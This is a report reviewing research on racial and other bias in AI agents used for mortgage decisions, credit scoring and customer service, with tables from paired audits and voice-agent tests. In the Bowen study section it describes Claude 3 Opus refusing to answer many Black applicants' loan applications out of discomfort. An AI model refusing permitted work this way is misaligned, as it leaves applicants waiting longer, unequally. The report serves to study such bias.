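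Drift caused by a bias that all the agents share can also be mistaken for the influence of a few biased agents. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 copies of a Llama model discuss four political topics. Up to ten copies held a fixed extreme opinion, and the rest began with moderate views on a scale from −2 to +2. With ten fixed agents, the others moved 1.49 to 1.92 points towards the extreme. But on three of the four topics, they moved 0.66 to 0.78 points in that direction even when no agent had a fixed opinion. On climate change, two fixed agents produced a smaller shift (0.61) than none (0.77). Removing a biased agent from such a team would leave much of the drift in place. The experiment concerned political opinions, so the size of these effects may not carry over to decisions about people.

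The purpose developers give a discussion can affect bias more than the number of agents does. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), agents answered questions in which the correct answer was "unknown" and the alternatives were stereotypes. The researchers counted a four-agent team as unbiased only if no agent gave a stereotyped final answer.

| GPT-4.1-mini agents | Alone | Cooperating | Debating | Competing |
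|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group identity | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Representing opposed social groups | 86.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 26.7% |

Teams are held to a stricter standard than single agents because all four agents must avoid stereotypes. If each agent did so 93.1% of the time and erred independently, all four would do so only 75% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so the team's score should be compared with a figure somewhere between 75% and 93.1%. Cooperation therefore did no visible harm in the top row and may have helped. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0% alone and 59.6% in cooperating teams without group identities, but the stricter standard could account for the entire drop.

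Four independent agents that each avoid stereotypes 86.4% of the time would all avoid them 56% of the time, so the fall to 26.7% means that competition between agents with opposed identities itself made the answers worse. A lender has little reason to tell its agents to speak for rival social groups, but it might have one agent argue for a loan and another against it. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that it should ask those agents to examine each other's reasons rather than to win. The researchers also found that teams did better when agents saw fewer of each other's answers, as Okawa's equation predicts.

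A component that cannot read the agents' arguments may be a stronger safeguard. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict whether students would pass a course, and secretly instructed some of them to favour one sex in borderline cases. They then added a conventional statistical predictor and a judge, which was another language model. When the agent and the predictor agreed, the system used the predictor's estimate, and when they disagreed, the judge decided. When only the predicting agent was biased towards female students, this cut the resulting shift in mathematics predictions by 74% on average.

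The protection weakened when the researchers biased every agent, including the judge. For Gemini 3, the shift was then 0.366, almost twice the sum of the shifts from biasing each agent separately (0.188). Wu and colleagues conclude that agents jointly amplify bias beyond the sum of their individual effects. In this three-agent system, however, the combined shift exceeded the sum only for Gemini 3 and, by a small amount, GPT-5.4. It was smaller than the sum for the other three models, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen.

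Their measure would also miss any bias that the statistical predictor had learned from old records, a limitation that matters for lending. It records how far the secret instructions moved the system's predictions, and a learned bias would be present with or without those instructions.

### Whether fair parts make a fair whole

A lending system can be unfair even if every component has passed a fairness test, so a vendor can't prove the system is fair by citing those tests alone. Five screens that each pass 75% of both groups can still produce approval rates of 24% and 52%. If "fair" only means above the four-fifths mark, every screen can pass and the system can still fail, even when the lender tests each screen on the right people, as the five ratios of 0.95 showed.

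The vendor could argue more narrowly that the whole sequence treats the groups equally if every screen does so among the people who reach it, by the standard that matters for the final decision. This is true, because the ratios are then all 1 and so is their product. But to check that every screen meets this condition, the lender has to follow applicants through every step, and it can then compare the final outcomes directly. The argument also doesn't cover agents that change one another's answers.

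An unfair component also does not prove that the whole system is unfair. The company that favoured minority applicants for interviews and majority applicants for jobs still hired in proportion. Dwork and Ilvento show that designers can combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system. But refusing to interview someone because of race may be unlawful whatever the final hiring results.

Once a test of the whole system has revealed a gap, tests of the parts are still useful for finding its source. Morla and colleagues designed their benchmark to run decisions at five levels of complexity, including one in which agents deliberate. A lender that runs the same applications at each level can see which added step changes the gap, and then remove or redesign that step.

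## Loan decisions

Most published tests of language models as lenders cover a single step, the loan decision. Researchers give one model a short application, with no memory, tools or other agents, and record its answer. An agent does much more, but lenders now use agents to make that decision or to prepare it for a person.

### What agents do and what people still decide

In mortgage lending, agents review documents, score credit, assess risk and write to borrowers, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). MAYA, an agent from the software company Tavant, can produce a pre-approval letter for a particular buyer and amount after one request from an estate agent. Tavant's platform supports more than 400,000 borrowers, and the company reports that refinancing applications now take 33% less time. In business lending, AI tools score companies and draft the memos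 that bankers read before they decide. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks often allow this without updating their own rules.

People are still responsible for mortgage decisions in the United States. Federal licensing law does not require an AI loan officer to hold a licence, but other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person (Finkelstein, 2026, *Wither AI*). The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade group, also supports keeping a person involved (Wolak, 2026, *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*).

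An agent's recommendation matters even when the agent cannot refuse a loan, because the person who signs off may not assess the application independently. If an agent has read the payslips and written that the applicant's income is "hard to verify", the underwriter (the employee who approves or refuses the loan) starts from that description. In the hiring experiments mentioned earlier, people who worked with a moderately biased model adopted its preferences almost exactly.

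### The same application with a different race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues asked language models whether to approve each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, and at what interest rate. The applications came from records that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public version of these records leaves out credit scores, so the researchers supplied a score of 640, 715 or 790. They also labelled each applicant as Black or white. This produced six versions of each application, all with the same income, loan amount, property value and debts. This kind of test is called a paired audit because it compares decisions on cases that differ only in a protected characteristic or a proxy for one.

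The table gives the results for eight models. Interest rates are in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.57 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.91 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 1.00 | 9 |
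| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.91 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.99 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.88 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 1.00 | 24 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Three of them approved Black applicants as often as the comparison group, so an audit that counted only approvals would have missed the difference in the rates they recommended.

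Seven of the eight models would have passed the four-fifths test, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. GPT-4 Turbo's ratio was 0.91, yet it refused about 13% of Black applicants and 4% of white ones, roughly a threefold difference. When a lender approves nearly everyone, the ratio of approval rates stays close to 1 even if the refusals fall mostly on one group.

Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every application from white applicants but only 74% of those from Black applicants, even after ten attempts. Its responses often cited discomfort with making a recommendation when race was among the facts. If a lender sent the unanswered applications to human review, Black applicants would have to wait for a decision far more often than white applicants.

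Averaged across the models, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The approval figure varies widely between models, at about 120 points for GPT-4 Turbo and roughly zero for GPT-4. It also depends on how strongly credit scores affect a model's decisions. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the largest approval gap, at 32 percentage points, but this equals only about 67 points of credit score because its approvals depended heavily on scores. GPT-4 Turbo's approvals depended on them much less, so its smaller gap converts into more points.

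Bowen and colleagues studied GPT-4 Turbo most closely and found that the label did the most harm to people whose applications were already weak. The approval gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with a low score of about 654. The interest rate gap was 35 basis points for the first group and 47 for the second. On an average loan of $334,000, 47 basis points adds about $99 to the monthly payment, or $35,700 over 30 years. The gaps were also wider for applicants with heavier debts or smaller deposits.

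Other labels had smaller effects. Compared with an application that gave no race, describing the applicant as Hispanic lowered the approval rate by 1.2 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 12 basis points, while describing the applicant as white or Asian slightly lowered the interest rate. The approval rate for 70-year-olds was 1.6 percentage points lower than for 30-year-olds, and their interest rate was 17 basis points higher. There was no significant difference between men and women.

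Lenders seldom tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested proxies for it. With names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, the approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points and the interest gap to 10 basis points. They then gave the model a city instead of a name, using the cities with the largest and smallest Black share of residents in each state. Interest rates were 6 basis points higher for the cities with the larger share, and approvals did not differ significantly. The model may have been responding partly to class or local wealth, which names and cities can also suggest.

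These models are now old, and the gaps in the table may not carry over to the far more capable ones lenders can now buy. But the gaps did not shrink steadily with capability in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had much larger gaps than the earlier GPT-4.

### Real lenders and real repayments

A paired audit can show whether race changes a model's answer, but not whether the model lends better or worse than the people it might replace. To make that comparison, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved mortgages with records from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans. The records include true credit scores and show which borrowers later fell at least 30 days behind on payments. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo suggest an interest rate for each loan.

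The table compares the rates for Black and white borrowers. The last column adjusts for differences in credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

| Who set the rate | Extra interest for Black borrowers | After allowing for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 basis points | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race withheld | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race given | 68 | 43 |

Without race in the application, the model treated borrowers with similar finances about equally, as the real lenders did. The values of 3 and 6 in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. Telling the model the borrower's race created a large racial gap that was not present in the lenders' decisions.

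In the first column, the model's overall gap was twice the lenders' even with race withheld, probably because the model reacted more strongly to credit scores. A one-standard-deviation difference in scores changed the model's rate by about 46 basis points and the lenders' by about 18. Black borrowers had lower scores on average, so the model's stronger response widened the gap between the groups. This is amplification relative to the lenders' raw gap, although the model never received the borrower's race and may have been applying one rule to everyone.

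GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates predicted missed payments better than the lenders' own pricing did. That advantage disappeared once the researchers took credit scores into account, so it came mostly from using the scores well and little from other information.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the extra interest the model charged when it knew a borrower's race makes no business sense, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. The repayment data give this argument only weak support. The measured difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, which implies that the sample contained only about 50 Black borrowers. The true difference could be anywhere from −7 to +9 points. The sample also excludes everyone whom lenders refused. The paired audit is stronger evidence because the two applicants were identical on paper except for race.

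### The same application in a different neighbourhood

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, kept the applicant the same and changed the neighbourhood. They took mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and matched each one to a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. They then gave a model each application twice, changing only the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents. This produced 8,373 pairs from five states.

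The study tested four small open models, which anyone can download and run. Llama-3.1-8B refused applications more often with the minority neighbourhood than with the white one in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic areas in New York, where it refused 54.7% of applications with the original neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white one. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the gap was 12.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B.

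Two features of the design probably make these gaps larger than a lender would see. Real lenders had already rejected every application, so many were close calls in which a small influence could change the decision. In Bowen and colleagues' more typical sample, lenders had approved 92%. The researchers also left out credit scores, which the public data lack. A model given little information about an applicant may rely more on the average for her area.

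Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race, but they put its minority share directly into the prompt. Their test therefore shows how a model uses a racial statistic, but not whether it would infer one from an address, which is the more common situation. Bowen and colleagues came closer to that situation with their city test and found a much weaker effect.

The ranking of the same two models can also reverse from one test to another. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) compared the interest rates that five open models offered to 197 simulated applicants, each described once as Black and once as white. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in the neighbourhood test but the smallest here, at 5 basis points. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in the neighbourhood test, but here it offered applicants rates 14 basis points higher when they were described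 as Black. A lender that relied on only one of these studies could therefore choose a model that showed more bias in the other.

### Reasons for refusal

American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, which people can use to correct an error or prepare a better application. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose from the nine reasons that lenders report to the government, such as too much debt or too little cash. They compared the reasons a model chose when it had refused both versions of an application.

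The models usually gave more reasons for applications from minority areas, and even Mistral-7B did so. For Hispanic areas in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons with the original neighbourhood and 2.56 when a white one was substituted. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the original applications and 7.7% of the altered ones. Those percentages come from fewer than 80 pairs, but the pattern appeared in all five states. An applicant can't act on "Other" as she could on a reason such as too little cash, which she could address by saving more or dispute with a bank statement.

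Some of the reasons the models gave for refusing loans had no basis in the application. The finance-adapted model cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for Black areas in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched white areas, although the prompt contained no information about credit. Llama-3.1-8B cited poor collateral (the property that secures the loan) in 39.7% of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York and 25.4% for the matched white areas, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both.

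The researchers also checked whether the models had simply picked up lenders' habits. They measured agreement by dividing the number of reasons the model and the real lender shared by the number of different reasons the two gave in total. If the lender cited debt and the model cited debt and collateral, the score would be one half. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, agreement was usually slightly lower for the minority-area version, even though the lender had seen that version. Most of the extra reasons were therefore not ones the lender had given.

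A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so these results don't show how the models reasoned. The results still matter if a lender copies the stated reasons into its letters to applicants. Tests of a lender's agent should therefore cover the text that applicants receive as well as approvals and interest rates.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be biased. Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of their two questions to GPT-4 Turbo. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score. The interest gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points, as rates dropped by about 32 basis points for Black applicants and 11 for white applicants.

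Agarwal and colleagues had much less success. They tried three instructions, and the table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, adapted to finance | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
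| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Telling the model to act as an examiner and telling it to obey the law each widened the gap in three models. Telling it to ignore the neighbourhood worked best. That instruction more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and nearly removed Mistral-7B's already tiny gap, but it barely narrowed the gap for the finance-adapted model and slightly widened it for Qwen2.5-7B.

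Instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing loans. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to obey the law, it gave minority-area applicants fewer specific reasons and chose "Other" more often. For Black areas in Illinois, it used "Other" in 68.1% of refusals, compared with 41.7% for the white-area versions. When told to ignore the neighbourhood, Llama-3.1-8B began citing credit history more often for minority areas. A lender that looked only at Llama's refusal rates would have seen a smaller gap and missed this change.

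Cook and Kazinnik found signs of race in the models' internal calculations and argue that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. They did not test an instruction, so their results do not contradict those of Bowen and colleagues. If an instruction does close the approval gap, applicants benefit, whatever remains inside the model. But the gap may reopen if the wording, the model or the type of application changes.

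Several differences between the two tests could explain why instructions worked in one and often failed in the other. GPT-4 Turbo was a large commercial model, while the four open models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the smaller models may have been worse at following a general rule. Bowen and colleagues placed their instruction right before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the opening message. Agarwal and colleagues also used a conversation format that the models had not been trained on, which they admit could have weakened the instruction. A line that reads "Race: Black" may also be easier to ignore than a neighbourhood statistic that looks like ordinary financial data, especially when the credit score is missing.

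The wording of the instruction also seems to matter. Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair-lending law, which removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. The plain sentence removed more of both. This fits with the legal instruction's poor results in the later study. Nobody has yet tested the same instructions on the same applications with both kinds of model, so it is unknown how much each explanation matters.

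The role an agent is given can change its loan decisions, even if that role has nothing to do with fairness. Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral-7B that it was a loan officer of a particular race and gave it only each applicant's credit score and race. As a white officer, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants, and as a Black officer, 37 basis points less. When it had full financial details, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a white officer and 7 as a Black officer. Developers who give an agent a name and personality to make it friendlier would therefore do well to retest it.

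Cook and Kazinnik propose adjusting the model's internal calculations so that race has less influence on the answer. This reduced the gaps by about a third on average and by about 70% in the best cases. For Mistral-7B with full financial details, the average difference fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tuned the strength of the adjustment on the same applicants they used to measure its effect. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a commercial model does not have.

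Withholding the information is simpler than asking a model to ignore it. GPT-4 Turbo's extra charge, after allowing for risk, was 43 basis points when it was given the applicant's race and about 6 when it was not. The neighbourhood gaps existed only because the prompt included neighbourhood statistics, which the lender can delete. Names are harder to keep out, since they appear on payslips, bank statements and emails. One component can read these documents and pass only the financial facts to a second, which makes the recommendation without seeing a name. The lender would still have to check that the summary did not indicate race in another way, for example by mentioning a historically Black university.

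Cook and Kazinnik tested such a clue by comparing graduates of historically Black Howard University with graduates of Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. When full financial details were included, the Howard graduates paid an average of 1 to 16 basis points more, depending on the model. The two universities also differ in religion and region, so race may not account for all of the difference.

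### The record of human lenders and older software

An agent with a racial gap in its decisions might still be fairer than the loan officers it replaces, so its record should be compared with theirs. In 2018 and 2019, American lenders refused 18% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of white ones. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential government data on nearly 9 million applications to estimate how much of this gap came from lenders treating similar applicants differently.

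Most American mortgage applications go through an automated underwriting system, a type of program that lenders have used for years. These systems are run by a government agency or a government-sponsored company, and they estimate risk from facts such as credit history, debt and savings. They are not allowed to use race or a proxy for it, such as neighbourhood. They only advise, and a human underwriter makes the final decision.

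The unadjusted gap in refusals between Black and white applicants was 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points among applicants who had received the same automated recommendation. When Bhutta and colleagues also controlled for credit score, debt, loan size, income, county and lender, the gap was 2 points for Black applicants, 1.0 for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants. They compare these gaps with a well-known study of the early 1990s, which found about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, and conclude that lenders have become much fairer.

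Even the remaining 2-point gap may overstate unequal treatment. The automated systems refused Black applicants slightly more often than white applicants who looked identical in the data. Since these systems cannot use race, they must have been responding to something the data left out, such as savings. The unexplained gap was also larger at stricter lenders and close to zero at the most lenient ones, as one would expect if strict lenders were applying tough standards to facts the researchers could not see.

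If loan officers add at most about 2 points to the 9-point gap, the raw gap is a poor measure of their prejudice, and replacing them with an even-handed agent would leave most of it in place. An agent could also widen the gap considerably. When told an applicant's race, GPT-4 Turbo added 8.5 points between people with identical finances. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and years.

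Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination narrowly, as treating people differently when their recorded risk is the same. They take credit scores as given, though the scores may reflect earlier discrimination in jobs or housing and are less accurate for some groups because of thin credit files. They also do not test whether strict standards that shut out more Black applicants are necessary, which is the question in a disparate-impact case. The researchers acknowledge these limits, and they found one sign of unequal treatment elsewhere: minority borrowers who got a mortgage received worse service, such as late closings.

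Hurtado and Sakong found in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* that minority applicants had worse access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller, but the gap in cost was slightly larger. These associations do not prove that the software caused either difference, because lenders may choose which applications to automate.

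On the whole, this evidence favours automation like the mortgage programs, which use a fixed list of financial facts, exclude race and neighbourhood, and undergo regular reviews for compliance with fair-lending law. An agent that reads a whole file and decides what is relevant has none of these limits unless the lender builds them in. Lenders can combine the two by having the agent collect and check the documents while the older program assesses the risk. They would then need to monitor what the agent does when it disagrees with the program, since human underwriters sometimes override the program and an agent might too.

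### Accuracy against fairness

When an agent calls a scoring model as a tool, it inherits any gap between groups in that model's results. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) measured such gaps using 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. The study compared a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and economic position, with everyone else. None of the models received sensitive traits such as ethnicity.

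A simple statistical model ranked about 73% of pairs of good and bad borrowers correctly (an AUC of 0.734). Its adverse impact ratio was 0.67, well below four-fifths. Creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than other creditworthy people. A more flexible model, a neural network, was more accurate (an AUC of 0.792) but had a ratio of only 0.58, so a lender that switched to it would have widened the gap between the groups.

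Alcarva's result is compatible with Albanesi and Vamossy's finding that a better model helped disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Albanesi and Vamossy measured how accurately a model ranked borrowers within each kind of neighbourhood, while Alcarva's ratio is based on how many people in each group are approved. A model can become more accurate for a group and still approve fewer of its members, for example if it identifies bad risks that the old model missed.

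Alcarva then used training methods meant to make the models fairer. One method, reweighing, gives some training examples more influence so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Another, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. This produced a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

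The second result beat the simple model on both accuracy and equal approval between groups, so a lender that currently uses the simple model could improve on both. It would get about 27 more pairs wrong in every 1,000 than the unmodified neural network, so the trade-off exists only for a lender that would otherwise use the most accurate model available.

How much money that would cost a lender is uncertain, because AUC measures how well a model ranks all applicants, while profit depends mainly on the applicants near the cut-off. A better ratio also doesn't guarantee equality of opportunity, and selective labels probably distort these figures too. The data come from one lender, so they can't show how much lenders generally lose by being fairer, but they do show that an accurate model doesn't always require a large gap.

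### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan lender. Her office alleged that the company's automated underwriting had put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. Because Earnest settled, no court tested the allegations.

Earnest's model judged applicants partly by the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. According to the attorney general, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. A graduate with a good salary and no missed payments could score lower because other former students of her college had defaulted. The lender could argue that the rate helps predict repayment, but under a disparate-impact rule it would have to show that it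 needed the rate, and a model that used the applicant's own income and payment history might predict repayment nearly as well without it.

Her office also alleged that Earnest had trained its model on its employees' discretionary decisions and had not tested its models for disparate impact. If so, the model could have reproduced earlier underwriters' judgements without anyone noticing. Under the settlement, the company agreed to set up an oversight system for its AI models that includes fair-lending tests.

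Another allegation concerned Earnest's rule of automatically refusing applicants who did not have at least a green card, the document that proves permanent residence. The rule involved no machine learning. An agent could apply such a rule just as consistently if it found one in the lender's policy manual, and retraining the model would not remove the rule.

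## Customer service

When an American lender refuses an application, it has to give reasons, so the applicant at least knows that someone made a decision. A customer who gets worse service than others usually never finds out. The company's AI agent answered her call and didn't refuse any request, but it may have misheard her name, kept her waiting, given her wrong advice, offered her less money or failed to transfer her to a person. Each of these problems can come from different data.

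| What can be unequal | Data behind it | How a gap can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Being understood | Speech recordings | The recordings include few speakers with some accents |
| Waiting time | Customer-value scores | People who are expected to spend less wait longer |
| Accuracy of advice | Policy pages, past transcripts | A page is out of date, or few past customers phrased the question this way |
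| Refunds and offers | Past transcripts and decisions | Earlier staff were more generous to some customers |
| Transfer to a person | Satisfaction scores | Customers who leave no rating have no influence on what the agent learns |

### Being understood

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is considered useless, 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips produced useless transcripts.

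The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so word choice could not explain it. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the gap to the part of each system that matches sounds to words, and recommend training it on more recordings of African American English. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the East, so region may have contributed. But error rates in Rochester, where the Black speakers used the fewest dialect features, were close to those in California.

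Those systems are now old, but a service agent still has to transcribe some things, such as names, almost perfectly. Suppose it transcribes each letter correctly 98% of the time for one group and 95% for another. It will then get a ten-letter name right 82% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. If the name has to match the customer's record before the agent will do anything else, a 3-point gap in letter accuracy becomes a 22-point gap in how often these customers get past the first step.

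*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that this identity check was the main obstacle for voice agents. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. Synthetic callers gave the agents 114 retail tasks, such as returning an item or changing an order. Replacing American accents with a range of others cut the average completion rate from 55% to 44%. The rate fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent, from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's and from 45% to 44% for Google's.

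The size of the accent gap is a poor guide on its own for a shop choosing an agent. Google's agent has the smallest gap, but callers with other accents would do better with OpenAI's (60% against 44%). xAI's agent completed 39% of tasks when callers had accents, background noise and interruptions, 9 points more than with accents alone. With 114 tasks, that difference could easily be chance, though the 18-point drop probably is not. *τ-Voice* also changed the caller's personality along with the accent, a weakness that Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*. Their own tests of 12 systems varied such factors separately, and the effects of accent and noise still differed from system to system.

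AI agents can fail to find the records of customers who speak another language, as well as mishear them. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) reports results from 4,500 simulated calls in six languages. Completion rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 percentage points of the English rate, but the rate was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. Among the GPT and Gemini agents, exact searches for the customer's record succeeded in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones. Korean callers gave their family name first, and the agents often searched for it as a given name.

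Changing how records store names can help speakers of one language and hurt speakers of another. In a small test of 30 retail tasks, storing names in Chinese characters instead of Roman letters raised one GPT agent's completion rate in Mandarin from 37% to 53%. The equivalent change for Hindi lowered the rate in Hindi from 63% to 37%.

Tests involving disability are harder to find. *τ-Voice* warns that agents may fail people with speech impediments, but its tests did not include such callers.

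### Advice and refunds

Typing prevents mishearing, but the words can still reveal a customer's dialect. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real people to complete typed retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

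The study does not show what caused the extra failures. The agent may have misunderstood the dialect, or the groups may have presented the requests differently. Most of the studies in this section test agents with simulated customers, and this study shows a risk in doing so. Across levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real people by an average of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American English.

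Earlier work on dialect prejudice by Hofmann and colleagues gives one reason to expect unequal treatment. Models linked African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports a flaw in the paired tweets behind that result. The workers who rewrote the tweets in standard English also corrected the punctuation and often removed swearing. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained a greater number of common swear words than the rewritten version. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to rudeness or informality.

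Names seem to matter less, at least in ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared answers to users with different names and found no overall difference in quality by gender, race or ethnicity. A second model judged that harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. That model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race. The chats ranged from greetings to stories, so the study is weak evidence about refunds. A good result with names also doesn't rule out dialect bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the apparent bias depended on whether researchers used names, dialect, chat history or explicit labels.

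In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether the writing style of a complaint affects decisions about money. Two language models rewrote 1,000 real complaints about American financial companies in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, education, social status and location. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Complaints that seemed to come from older, college-educated or higher-status writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Adding or removing relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as style.

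Individual customers faced a larger risk. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. GPT-5-mini awarded money for 11.4% of the versions it saw, but its decision changed between versions for 22.9% of complaints. Most of this variation was not consistently linked to the type of writer. A customer who rewords a failed complaint and sends it again gets another chance, which favours people with the time and confidence to try.

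Priest also had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. Rewriting removed 94% of GPT-4o-mini's gap by education and 87% of its gap by social status. With another system, Jev, it reversed the gaps by age and education. It did not make either system's individual decisions clearly more consistent.

Past decisions can influence refunds too. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, each with the written policy and three similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted money back because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts without past cases, in none when the past cases were labelled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve".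 Over all 65 requests, switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The increase was still 29 points when the model was told not to rely on past decisions.

The largest Claude and GPT models in the study did not follow the labels in this way, but the facts of the past cases did affect their decisions. When the researchers removed the labels and showed past cases that clearly deserved approval, approval of the new requests fell by 13 to 41 points across all six Claude and GPT models. For example, a flat with ten minutes of hot water seemed like a minor inconvenience compared with a flat with no water at all.

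Yao and colleagues did not compare groups of customers, but both effects could produce a gap between groups. If staff used to refuse borderline requests from one group, a model that follows labels could keep refusing them. If people in another group complain only about serious problems, a moderate complaint from one of them may look trivial next to the group's past cases. Either could happen if the search tool tends to retrieve past cases from the customer's own group, for example because it matches customers' wording.

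### Waiting and reaching a person

A customer-value score predicts how much someone will spend with a company. If the company answers high scorers first, a customer who buys less after a bad experience gets a lower score and waits longer next time, which makes her buy less again. The score can predict her spending accurately throughout, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the feedback loop.

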